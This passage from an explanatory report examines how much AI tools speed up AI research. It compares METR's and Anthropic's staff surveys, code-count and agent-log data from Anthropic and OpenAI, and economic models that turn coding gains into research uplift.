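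METR also asked one of its value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The recalled 2025 figure is close to the 1.25x that developers in METR's first trial believed they had gained in early 2025. This is some evidence that people remember fairly well what they used to believe about AI, but the developers' belief in that trial was wrong. The 2027 forecast is easier to test, since METR can ask again that March. It implies that gains will grow more slowly, by 25% over the year, compared with about 54% the year before.

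### Consistency and its limits

METR checked the answers for signs of carelessness or contradiction and gave respondents points for each problem. For example, respondents got three points if they claimed to have used coding agents for longer than AI tools of any kind. They also got points if their answers about months and copies differed by a factor of three or more. METR removed ten of the 359 respondents because of their scores.

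Around a third of respondents to METR's survey gave answers with no problems. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Most of the main results stay about the same with a stricter or looser cutoff, but the median for speed can shift. The three value measures were moderately correlated.

These checks can catch people who clicked through without thinking, but they can't show whether anyone's estimate is right. A person who wrongly believes that AI doubled the value of their work can still give consistent answers. Some respondents may also have guessed that METR would compare their answers and made them consistent.

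METR tried to check the estimates against people's willingness to pay. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep access to AI tools for a month, which fits a fairly large gain. However, METR considers this weak evidence. It didn't know people's salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from employer and location. Some respondents said they would pay more than their whole estimated salary. Employees are also in some ways the wrong people to ask, because their employer gets most of the benefit of their extra work.

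METR looked closely at the seven respondents who had answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and read what they wrote about their work. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted it could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The other two had not provided enough information to judge.

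The review was informal, and METR acknowledges that its own biases could have affected it. Seven people out of 349 have almost no effect on a median, so their exaggeration doesn't undermine the typical answer of 1.4x to 2x. But their exaggeration is a good reason to be skeptical when one enthusiastic researcher reports a tenfold gain, especially if the extra work isn't visible.

### The dispute over Anthropic's fourfold gain

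Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a survey that asked technical staff how much more productive they were than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, so a few huge answers raise it less than they would an ordinary mean.) Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model. The system card doesn't include the survey question or the number of respondents.

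Greenblatt objected that readers couldn't tell what had increased fourfold or how confident Anthropic was in the claim. Read literally, the claim could mean a serial labor acceleration of 4x, as if everyone did everything four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and, if it were true, would expect AI to take over AI research years sooner.

Greenblatt's own guess was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x for Mythos Preview, or 1.75x counting only research engineering. In a comment reply on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt put the figure for the earlier Opus 4.5 at about 1.3x. These are low-confidence guesses that draw partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt believed that employees who had thought carefully would answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x, but this is also a self-report, and a second-hand one, so it isn't conclusive.

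Later that month, Anthropic published the question and more details in its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). The survey was an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer. Anthropic asked them how much more they had produced over the past week than they would have without any AI model. They were told to count only work on core team projects that they would be doing with or without AI. Anthropic also said that a quick estimate was fine and that people who hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview should skip the poll.

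The possible answers were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more. The lowest option was 1x, so people whom AI had slowed down couldn't report it. That probably affected few people by March 2026, but it could only raise the result.

Who responded may have mattered more. People who like a new model are more likely to answer a poll about it, and staff who hadn't really used the model were told to skip the poll. If another 130 staff didn't respond and would each have answered 1.5x, including them would lower the geometric mean from 4x to about 2.4x. Those 130 staff and their answers are invented, but they show that a figure for volunteers can differ a lot from a figure for the whole company.

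Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) discusses the poll again. It describes the respondents as employees from across Anthropic's research teams and repeats that the question was about projects they would have worked on regardless. But it gives about 4x as the median, where Anthropic had earlier given it as the geometric mean. Since 4x wasn't one of the options, the median could be exactly 4x only if 65 people chose 3x or less and 65 chose 5x or more. The median may instead have been 3x or 5x, or Anthropic may have confused the median with the geometric mean.

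In the same article, Anthropic said it expected the true uplift in March to have been somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the definition. It also cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible and said that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI. Anthropic had been more doubtful in the Opus 4.7 system card, where it considered the poll somewhat useful for tracking changes over time but was highly uncertain about the number itself.

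### How much of the disagreement remains

The published question partly addresses Greenblatt's objection because it is about output on core projects, which should exclude most side projects that people took up only because AI made them easy. Anthropic gives an example of such a project. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Counting a few projects like that could make a reported speedup enormous.

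The question still doesn't measure value. Extra charts, tests and reruns may count as output without improving a project's conclusions much. It is also unclear how people treated time spent in meetings or reading. If they thought mainly about hands-on work, an answer of 4x could be correct for that work and consistent with Greenblatt's 1.55x for the whole job. The researcher described earlier, who codes for half the day with a 4x time saving, gets an uplift of only 1.6x on the old mix of work.

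In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one reader argued that bottlenecks could explain the gap. If AI speeds up only the slowest step of a project fourfold, the next slowest step soon limits the project. Greenblatt agreed that this happens but doubted that it was the main reason for a lower company-wide figure. Another reader pointed out that a company can move people to whichever step is now slowest, which would recover some of the lost speedup.

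Ordinary errors in self-reports could also account for the gap between 4x and Greenblatt's guess. METR's respondents gave a median of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. If Anthropic's staff were really estimating speed, and the same ratio applies to them, 4x in speed would correspond to between 1.9x and 2.7x in value. If they also overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the range becomes 1.2x to 1.8x. But these corrections come from other people using other tools, and they may remove some low-value work twice, because Anthropic's question already excluded side projects. The true gain could therefore easily be above 2x.

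Anthropic's checks on its staff's early claims are another reason to discount first impressions. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic looked into each claim, the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

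Anthropic also asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of reaching that level with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the answers with the staff, as they had for its previous model. Anthropic was arguing in the system card that Mythos Preview could not yet automate its research, so it had a reason to emphasize such evidence. Still, staff who work with AI every day seem to give lower estimates when asked for details.

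Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure in a podcast released on February 13, shortly before the Slack poll. He estimated that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, according to a reader who quotes the podcast under Redwood Research's post. This seems to refer to the company's progress as a whole, which AI could speed up much less than individual work. The estimate also came before most staff were asked about Mythos Preview, so it doesn't contradict the poll. But a funder who planned around 4x when the relevant figure was 1.2x would make a very large mistake.

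| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity | Mean 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 system card | 16 staff | Productivity | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output on core projects | Geometric mean about 4x |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | Medians 1.4x to 2x |
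| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | Median 3x |

The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.5x to 4x in seven months. Some of the increase is probably real, because the models improved during that time, but each survey used different people, a different question or a different kind of average. One reader of Greenblatt's post divided 4 by the earlier mean of 2.52 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity than Opus 4.6, but the 4 is a geometric mean and the 2.52 is an ordinary one. The medians Anthropic reported, 2x and 4x, give an improvement of 100%.

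Anthropic didn't run a new staff survey for Claude Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Mythos Preview. The company said it expected to rely more on direct measurements of how much AI speeds up its researchers.

### Running a more useful survey

A safety organization that wants to survey its own staff should ask about value first. A good starting point is METR's question about how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, although respondents find value harder to think about than time. Asking about speed as well takes little extra effort. If someone reports a 5x speedup and a 1.5x gain in value, the difference suggests that AI is mostly helping with extra work that matters less.

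A survey should specify which weeks respondents are estimating, whether to include meetings and reading, and whether "without AI" means no AI at all or last year's tools. The comparison with last year's tools is more useful to a team deciding whether to pay for a better model. The scale should allow for slowdowns, and open-ended answers avoid the problem of having no option between 3x and 5x. Many of METR's respondents complained that its survey was too long, so a few well-explained questions are better than a long list.

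METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much AI speeds up the people they work with. These managers and staff make decisions about what AI tools are worth, and METR expects their estimates to be more grounded and less biased than people's estimates of their own work. A research lead can compare how long a team's projects took this quarter with how long similar projects used to take. However, managers who pushed for AI tools may want to see them succeed, so it's wise to ask the researchers too and look into any large differences.

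Greenblatt cares more about hearing from employees who clearly understand the different kinds of uplift than about getting a representative sample. This would avoid some of the confusion between speed and value. But people who have thought a lot about AI progress may also have strong opinions about how fast it is, and their answers can't show how much a typical colleague gains. A team of twenty has less need to choose between the two, because someone can explain the definitions to everyone and discuss their answers with them. The discussion should include examples of finished work, since METR found its clearest cases of exaggeration by looking at what people had produced.

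Published results should include the exact question, how many people received it, how many answered and how widely the answers varied. Greenblatt also asked AI companies to report how long people spent answering, and to say so if they consider a survey low-effort or not very meaningful. Greenblatt would like named leaders to give their own estimates using a precise definition. Ideally, an outside group would run the surveys so that companies could be compared. METR would also like its survey repeated inside major AI companies.

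Questions with real stakes might produce better answers than hypothetical ones. METR suggests asking people how much money they would need to give up AI for a month, and then actually taking it away from some of them. It also suggests asking employers the same question, since they receive more of the benefit, and asking about other productivity tools to see whether the amounts for AI are unusual. A small safety team might find a month without AI too disruptive, but even a week could show people which of their tasks depend on it.

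Repeating the survey with the same people can remove some of the bias. Suppose a researcher always overstates uplift by a factor of 1.5 and reports 1.5x in one year and 2.4x in the next. The true figures are 1x and 1.6x, but the ratio of the two answers still correctly shows that uplift grew by 60%. Surveying different people each time loses this advantage.

The method works only if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time. One reader of Greenblatt's post observed that people who have just received a major new model tend to think about the tasks it sped up and haven't yet noticed what now holds them back. A team that surveys its staff a week after one release and six months after the next could mistake fading excitement for a drop in productivity, so it should wait the same length of time after each release. METR wants to survey its participants again, which would let it compare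 the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 with what they report then.

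## Reading code counts and usage logs from AI companies

AI companies also have records of their staff's work, including the code staff add to company projects, the hours their agents run and the transcripts of their sessions with those agents. These records avoid some of the problems with surveys because they include people who would ignore a poll and don't depend on anyone's memory of how work went a year ago. A company can also calculate the same figure for a period before it had coding agents.

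A log can't show how much people would have done without AI. It also leaves out work done outside the tracked tools and counts a useless code change the same as a valuable one. METR (2026) separates evidence about the inputs to AI research, such as labor, from evidence about its outputs, such as faster improvement in AI models. Plans depend on the outputs, but improvements only show up after someone has built a better model, and it is hard to tell how much of them came from AI rather than from people or extra computing power. Most figures that companies publish are about inputs.

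### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes files generated by ordinary software.

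We can't work out the speedup from this figure, just as we can't from the 90% share that Greenblatt discussed. Claude's share could reach 80% because people write as much code as before and Claude adds four times that amount, or because the total stays the same and people write a fifth of what they used to. The same problem applies to the share that Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which also depends on how Anthropic divides its research into pieces and what it counts as leading one.

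The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, started rising in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. Given this timing, AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

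Still, Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Agents tend to write wordier code than people do. They also make it easy to add tests, tools and small repairs that people would previously have skipped. In August 2025, Anthropic classified 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances. The increase is smaller when measured in pull requests: engineers merged 67% more per day when Anthropic adopted Claude Code across its engineering teams, although this was in 2025, with weaker models.

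Estimating how long each change would have taken by hand partly corrects for wordy code. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, did this for the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models read each of 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the change without AI. Epoch AI spread the middle estimate over the days on which the contributor had saved work on that change, then added up each person's hours for each day.

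Among 41 core contributors, 8% of these days in the second quarter of 2026 produced at least 24 hours' worth of work, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the larger samples since then also show clear growth, from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025. By this measure, only about 25% of the days in the latest quarter produced at least 12 hours' worth of code, even though these contributors build a coding agent for a living.

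These estimates are rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no timings of real engineers to check them against. The method also ignores days without saved changes, so a week of thinking followed by one day of coding looks like one very productive day. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved because they are biased upward in the same way as uplift on new tasks.

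### How often agents succeed

Success rates are a closer measure of finished work than code counts. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether the agent in each Claude Code session had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

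In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two or three days. However, METR warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favor successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them.

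The judge behind the 76% figure may miss the same errors as the agent. If Claude misreads an experiment's results and the user doesn't notice, the session may count as a success. People may also get better at choosing work that suits the agent, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. Or they may start giving it harder problems, which would hide some of the model's improvement. Even a successful session can take longer than doing the work by hand.

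OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has similar data for the company's research organization. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. We can't tell from this how much time people saved, because an intervention may have taken anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. It does show that someone usually had to keep track of the work.

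OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine, which may include many of the ambiguous research problems where success is hardest to recognize. OpenAI's success rates also aren't comparable with Anthropic's 76%, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in, while Anthropic counts only sessions without corrections.

### Anthropic's test of research judgment

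Anthropic also used its logs to test whether Claude can choose what to do next in an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better.

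Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

These numbers don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose the moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so an equally able colleague might also have won most of the comparisons. The researchers had no similar chance to improve on Claude's worst decisions. Anthropic acknowledges this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

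Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, to check whether the judge was biased toward AI. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of decisions like those in the first set and 20% of decisions like those in the second would win about 24% overall if one in ten research decisions were of the first kind, and 42% if half were. Nobody knows the real split, and many decisions would fall between the two sets.

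The test is better for comparing models, because all were tested on the same moments. The 13-point improvement is encouraging, but with 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The judge also compared a step the researcher had taken with one nobody had tried, and a suggestion can look good but fail for reasons that only become clear when someone runs the experiment.

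### Agent hours and experiments

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and that the total counts all agents, including those that other agents launch.

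That is very different from 3.1 extra days of human research. An agent may do a day's work in twenty minutes, or it may run all night and produce nothing useful. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher ratio. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But this figure is for Anthropic's employees rather than a research organization, so it doesn't show that Anthropic gets twice as much out of its agents.

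More agent hours also create work for people. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They consider human attention the bottleneck, and they find that employees now spend time building tools to monitor their agents. They also found that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing users with non-users, although people may adopt a tool just when they have more to do.

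The agents are also expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI computing a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. A safety nonprofit that expects similar gains should check whether it can afford similar usage.

OpenAI's count of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than its count of agent hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, which would have let researchers run more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't measure how much researchers learned from each experiment. OpenAI expects its overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

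OpenAI also sorted its agents' text output by stage of research. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this measure probably understates the agents' role in planning. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

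Some of OpenAI's more convincing evidence comes from its internal help channels. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support in one of the main channels, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that receives those requests instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents apparently now provide some of the help that researchers would otherwise have asked colleagues for, which saves those colleagues time too.

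### From more code to finished work

Two studies from outside the AI companies follow developers' output further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

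Because other things changed at the company during that time, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate of the gain is 1.46x. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two other methods, which compare developers only with those who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither could rule out zero. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

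The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss bugs that take months to cause trouble and code that is hard to maintain.

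The company kept up with the extra code partly by having people review a smaller share of it. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying the comment rates by monthly output gives roughly 8.3 pull requests with human comments per developer before and 9.3 after, an increase of only about 12%. This may understate the growth in careful review, since reviewers can read code closely without commenting. But careful human review clearly didn't double, as the amount of code did.

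He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound rather than a typical gain, because the company had many new projects and didn't limit its spending on AI tools. Developers gained 44% in newer repositories and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that METR found on large, mature projects. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the developers' output.

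Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared the changes in their output. The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive agents" work alongside a developer, as Claude Code does. "All tools" adds the effects of autocomplete and of agents that work on a task alone.

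| What they counted | Interactive agents | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The gains are smaller for finished software than for code. With all the tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because agents that work alone can't publish a release and Demirer and colleagues therefore didn't estimate their effect on releases. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

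The estimates could also be too high if people adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, although Demirer and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran the same analysis on tools without AI. The figures for releases come only from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The measurements of agents end in December 2025, so they miss this year's models.

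Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes, combining them and preparing a release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at these later stages (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other). Their model is highly simplified, and it underpredicts how much interactive agents increased developers' files, commits and pull requests, probably because agents also help with some of the later stages. The gap between code and releases could therefore narrow as AI takes on more of that work.

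Even released software may not be useful to anyone. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four software marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

The 8.4x increase in lines of code is close to Anthropic's 8x, and it came with only 20% more releases. Anthropic's engineers probably finish more than 20% extra work, because they have newer models and because the GitHub sample includes many occasional coders, who tend to have the largest percentage gains in code. But the comparison shows that an eightfold increase in code is compatible with a much smaller increase in finished software. Estimating how much 8x speeds up research requires further assumptions about computing power and the parts of the job other than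 coding.

The same pattern probably holds in safety research, where the later stages include checking that an experiment measured the right thing and deciding what its result means. The size of the drop could be quite different, because a small research team may have no release process to slow it down, but its results may need much more thought than a routine software update. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer's advice to look at where people spend too much time and see how AI can help there. For a team with many unexamined results, that probably means using AI to help check them rather than to produce more.

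### Whether the logs separate safety teams

Neither Anthropic's June figures nor OpenAI's September figures separate safety researchers from other staff. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A safety team there could gain much more than average, or almost nothing, without OpenAI's figures showing it.

Anthropic's report on its August 2025 data lists the Alignment & Safety team separately, but only shows what the team used Claude Code for. Front-end development, often to build data visualizations, made up 7.5% of its use, the highest share of any team. The Pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used it for new features 54.6% of the time, and much of that was running extra experiments. These percentages show how each team divided its use of the tool, but not how much work the team did or how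 much faster it went.

Anthropic can already sort its transcripts by team and have Claude judge whether a session succeeded. It could probably publish success rates for its safety researchers without much extra work. A count of the safety projects they finished each quarter would be even more useful.

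## Working out research speedup from coding speedup

In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff get done, starting from the eightfold increase in the code they merge. Kwa calls this research uplift, which is another name for serial labor acceleration. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone probably give an uplift of more than 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. These are Kwa's own views, and others at METR disagree.

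### The basic model

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. A common way to combine two inputs in economics is the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code and *N* is the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, research uplift is

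*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is √8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, and is still quite uncertain about it.

METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests uses the same rule, and there doubling the pull requests raised the value of a day's work by 41%. Under this rule, people who use their time well spend the same share of it on coding however fast coding becomes, so other work stays constant. The estimate also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise to 3.22x.

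### When code can or can't replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people who want the most output will raise their ratio of code to other work by σ percent. When σ is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When σ is large, one can easily replace the other, as with butter and margarine.

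The general version is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1−β)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Let *g* be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. This can differ from *M*, because people may spend more or less of their day on code than they used to. If they divide their time as well as possible, then

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ−1)

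Kwa solved these for *M* = 8 and β = 0.5:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement, researchers soon have enough of it and put the hours they save into other work, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in the few hours they still spend on it. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller coding speedup accounts for the same amount of code.

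The cancellation is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, raising σ by one unit changes ln *U* by about β(1−β)[(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]. The bracketed term is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8x is close to that.

A team loses this advantage if it measures how much faster its staff code per hour. If *g* is 8, the formula gives an uplift of 2.2x when σ is 0.5 and 4.5x when σ is 2. Counting finished code is more informative for estimating research speedup than timing how fast people code, provided they spend their time sensibly.

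Very low values of σ don't fit the data. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to be coding 114 times faster than before and spending only 3.5% of their time on it. At σ = 0, code output could never have more than doubled. Kwa therefore considers values below 0.5 implausible, and notes that Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring what share of their time its researchers now spend coding.

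### When AI speeds up the less important code most

AI probably helps more with a throwaway script than with code that controls a large experiment. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. Kwa also assumes that the two are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

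If low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, speedups of 9.4x on that code and 2.1x on the rest would account for Anthropic's eightfold increase, and research uplift would be 2.33x. If it took up only 30%, the speedups would have to be 44.9x and 3.6x, and uplift would be 2.66x. Uplift is lower when more of the code is low-stakes because AI can then produce all the extra lines without speeding up the important code much. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible.

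The range of 2.33x to 2.66x is less robust than the basic result. At the nine-tenths share, changing how well the two kinds of code substitute for each other moves the answer by about 11% either way, which could lower 2.33x to about 2.1x.

### How the true figure could be below 2x

All of these results treat a line of code written in 2026 as equivalent to one written before 2025, but it may do less, because AI tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8x increase in lines of code by 1.83 gives an adjusted increase of 4.4x, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

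σ also matters a little more at 4.4x. With a single kind of code, uplift is 2.23x when σ is 0.5 and 1.97x when σ is 2.

Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for more than a factor of about two of the increase, because of the increase's timing. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones. Even if all of the rise to 2.5x was padding, the remaining growth of 3.2x would give an uplift of 1.8x in the basic model. But Kwa notes that code could become more bloated as researchers stop reading it.

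Cadillac tasks produce barely useful code, which is harder to correct for. The CES model already assumes that each extra piece of code adds less value than the last, so a further discount for low-value code could count the same problem twice. The discount makes sense only if people write more of this code than the model predicts.

Nate Rush of METR, who co-wrote the report on its first trial, thinks Kwa gives these problems too little weight. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that, after correcting for this, about half of the remaining code might have very little value. Anthropic would then have about 2.5 times as much real code, for an uplift of only 1.6x in the basic model. Rush agrees that a 2x uplift for a single researcher is plausible, but objects to changing one's mind so much because of one metric.

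The third problem is badly allocated time. The calculation treats the hours researchers spend on code as evidence of what the code is worth, but they may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Suppose AI makes coding five times faster per hour, and researchers go from spending half of their day on it to four-fifths. They produce eight times as much code, but only 40% as much of everything else. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, their output is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79 times what it was. If they had kept their original schedule, it would have been 2.24 times what it was.

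An outside observer can't easily detect this mistake, because coding five times faster for four-fifths of the day looks almost the same as the σ = 2 row in the table above, where researchers use their time well and gain 2.91x. Kwa expects the distortion to grow as AI improves, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

It's also not clear how well the 8x describes researchers, because it averages over everyone who contributed code to Anthropic in the past year, including people who aren't researchers. The average uplift would also be lower if the increase was uneven. For example, if half of the contributors produced twice as much code and the other half 14 times as much, the average increase in code would still be 8x, but the average uplift would be 2.6x instead of 2.83x. Kwa thinks a change in who contributes code is unlikely to explain much of the increase, while Rush is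 less sure.

Other forecasters give lower figures. The AI Futures Project published its authors' estimates of how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. One author's median was 2x, with a lower bound of about 1.04x based on METR's late-2025 trial. In the basic model, a 2x coding speedup gives a research uplift of only 1.4x, and it implies that the value of Anthropic's code only doubled while the number of lines grew eightfold. Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55x for all staff would require 2.4 times as much real code in the same model. These estimates draw partly on surveys and private impressions, so they don't refute Kwa's, but they show how much the result depends on the discount applied to the line count, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure.

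### The same tools on different projects

Kwa's figure of 0.5 for the coding share was a guess about researchers at an AI company, and the share varies much more across safety projects. The table applies the basic formula to three invented projects. The last column uses the 4.4x left after correcting for wordiness.

| Illustrative project | Coding share before AI | Uplift if code output grows 8x | Uplift if it grows 4.4x |
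|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual safety project | 20% | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| Mixed project | 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| Engineering-heavy evaluation project | 80% | 5.3x | 3.3x |

Suppose a funder has a conceptual project and an engineering-heavy one, each of which would take thirty person-years without AI. If the funder applied 2.83x to both, they would budget about eleven person-years for each. According to the 8x column, the conceptual project needs twenty and the engineering-heavy one needs six. The total would be nearly right, largely by coincidence, but the conceptual project would run out of money about halfway through.

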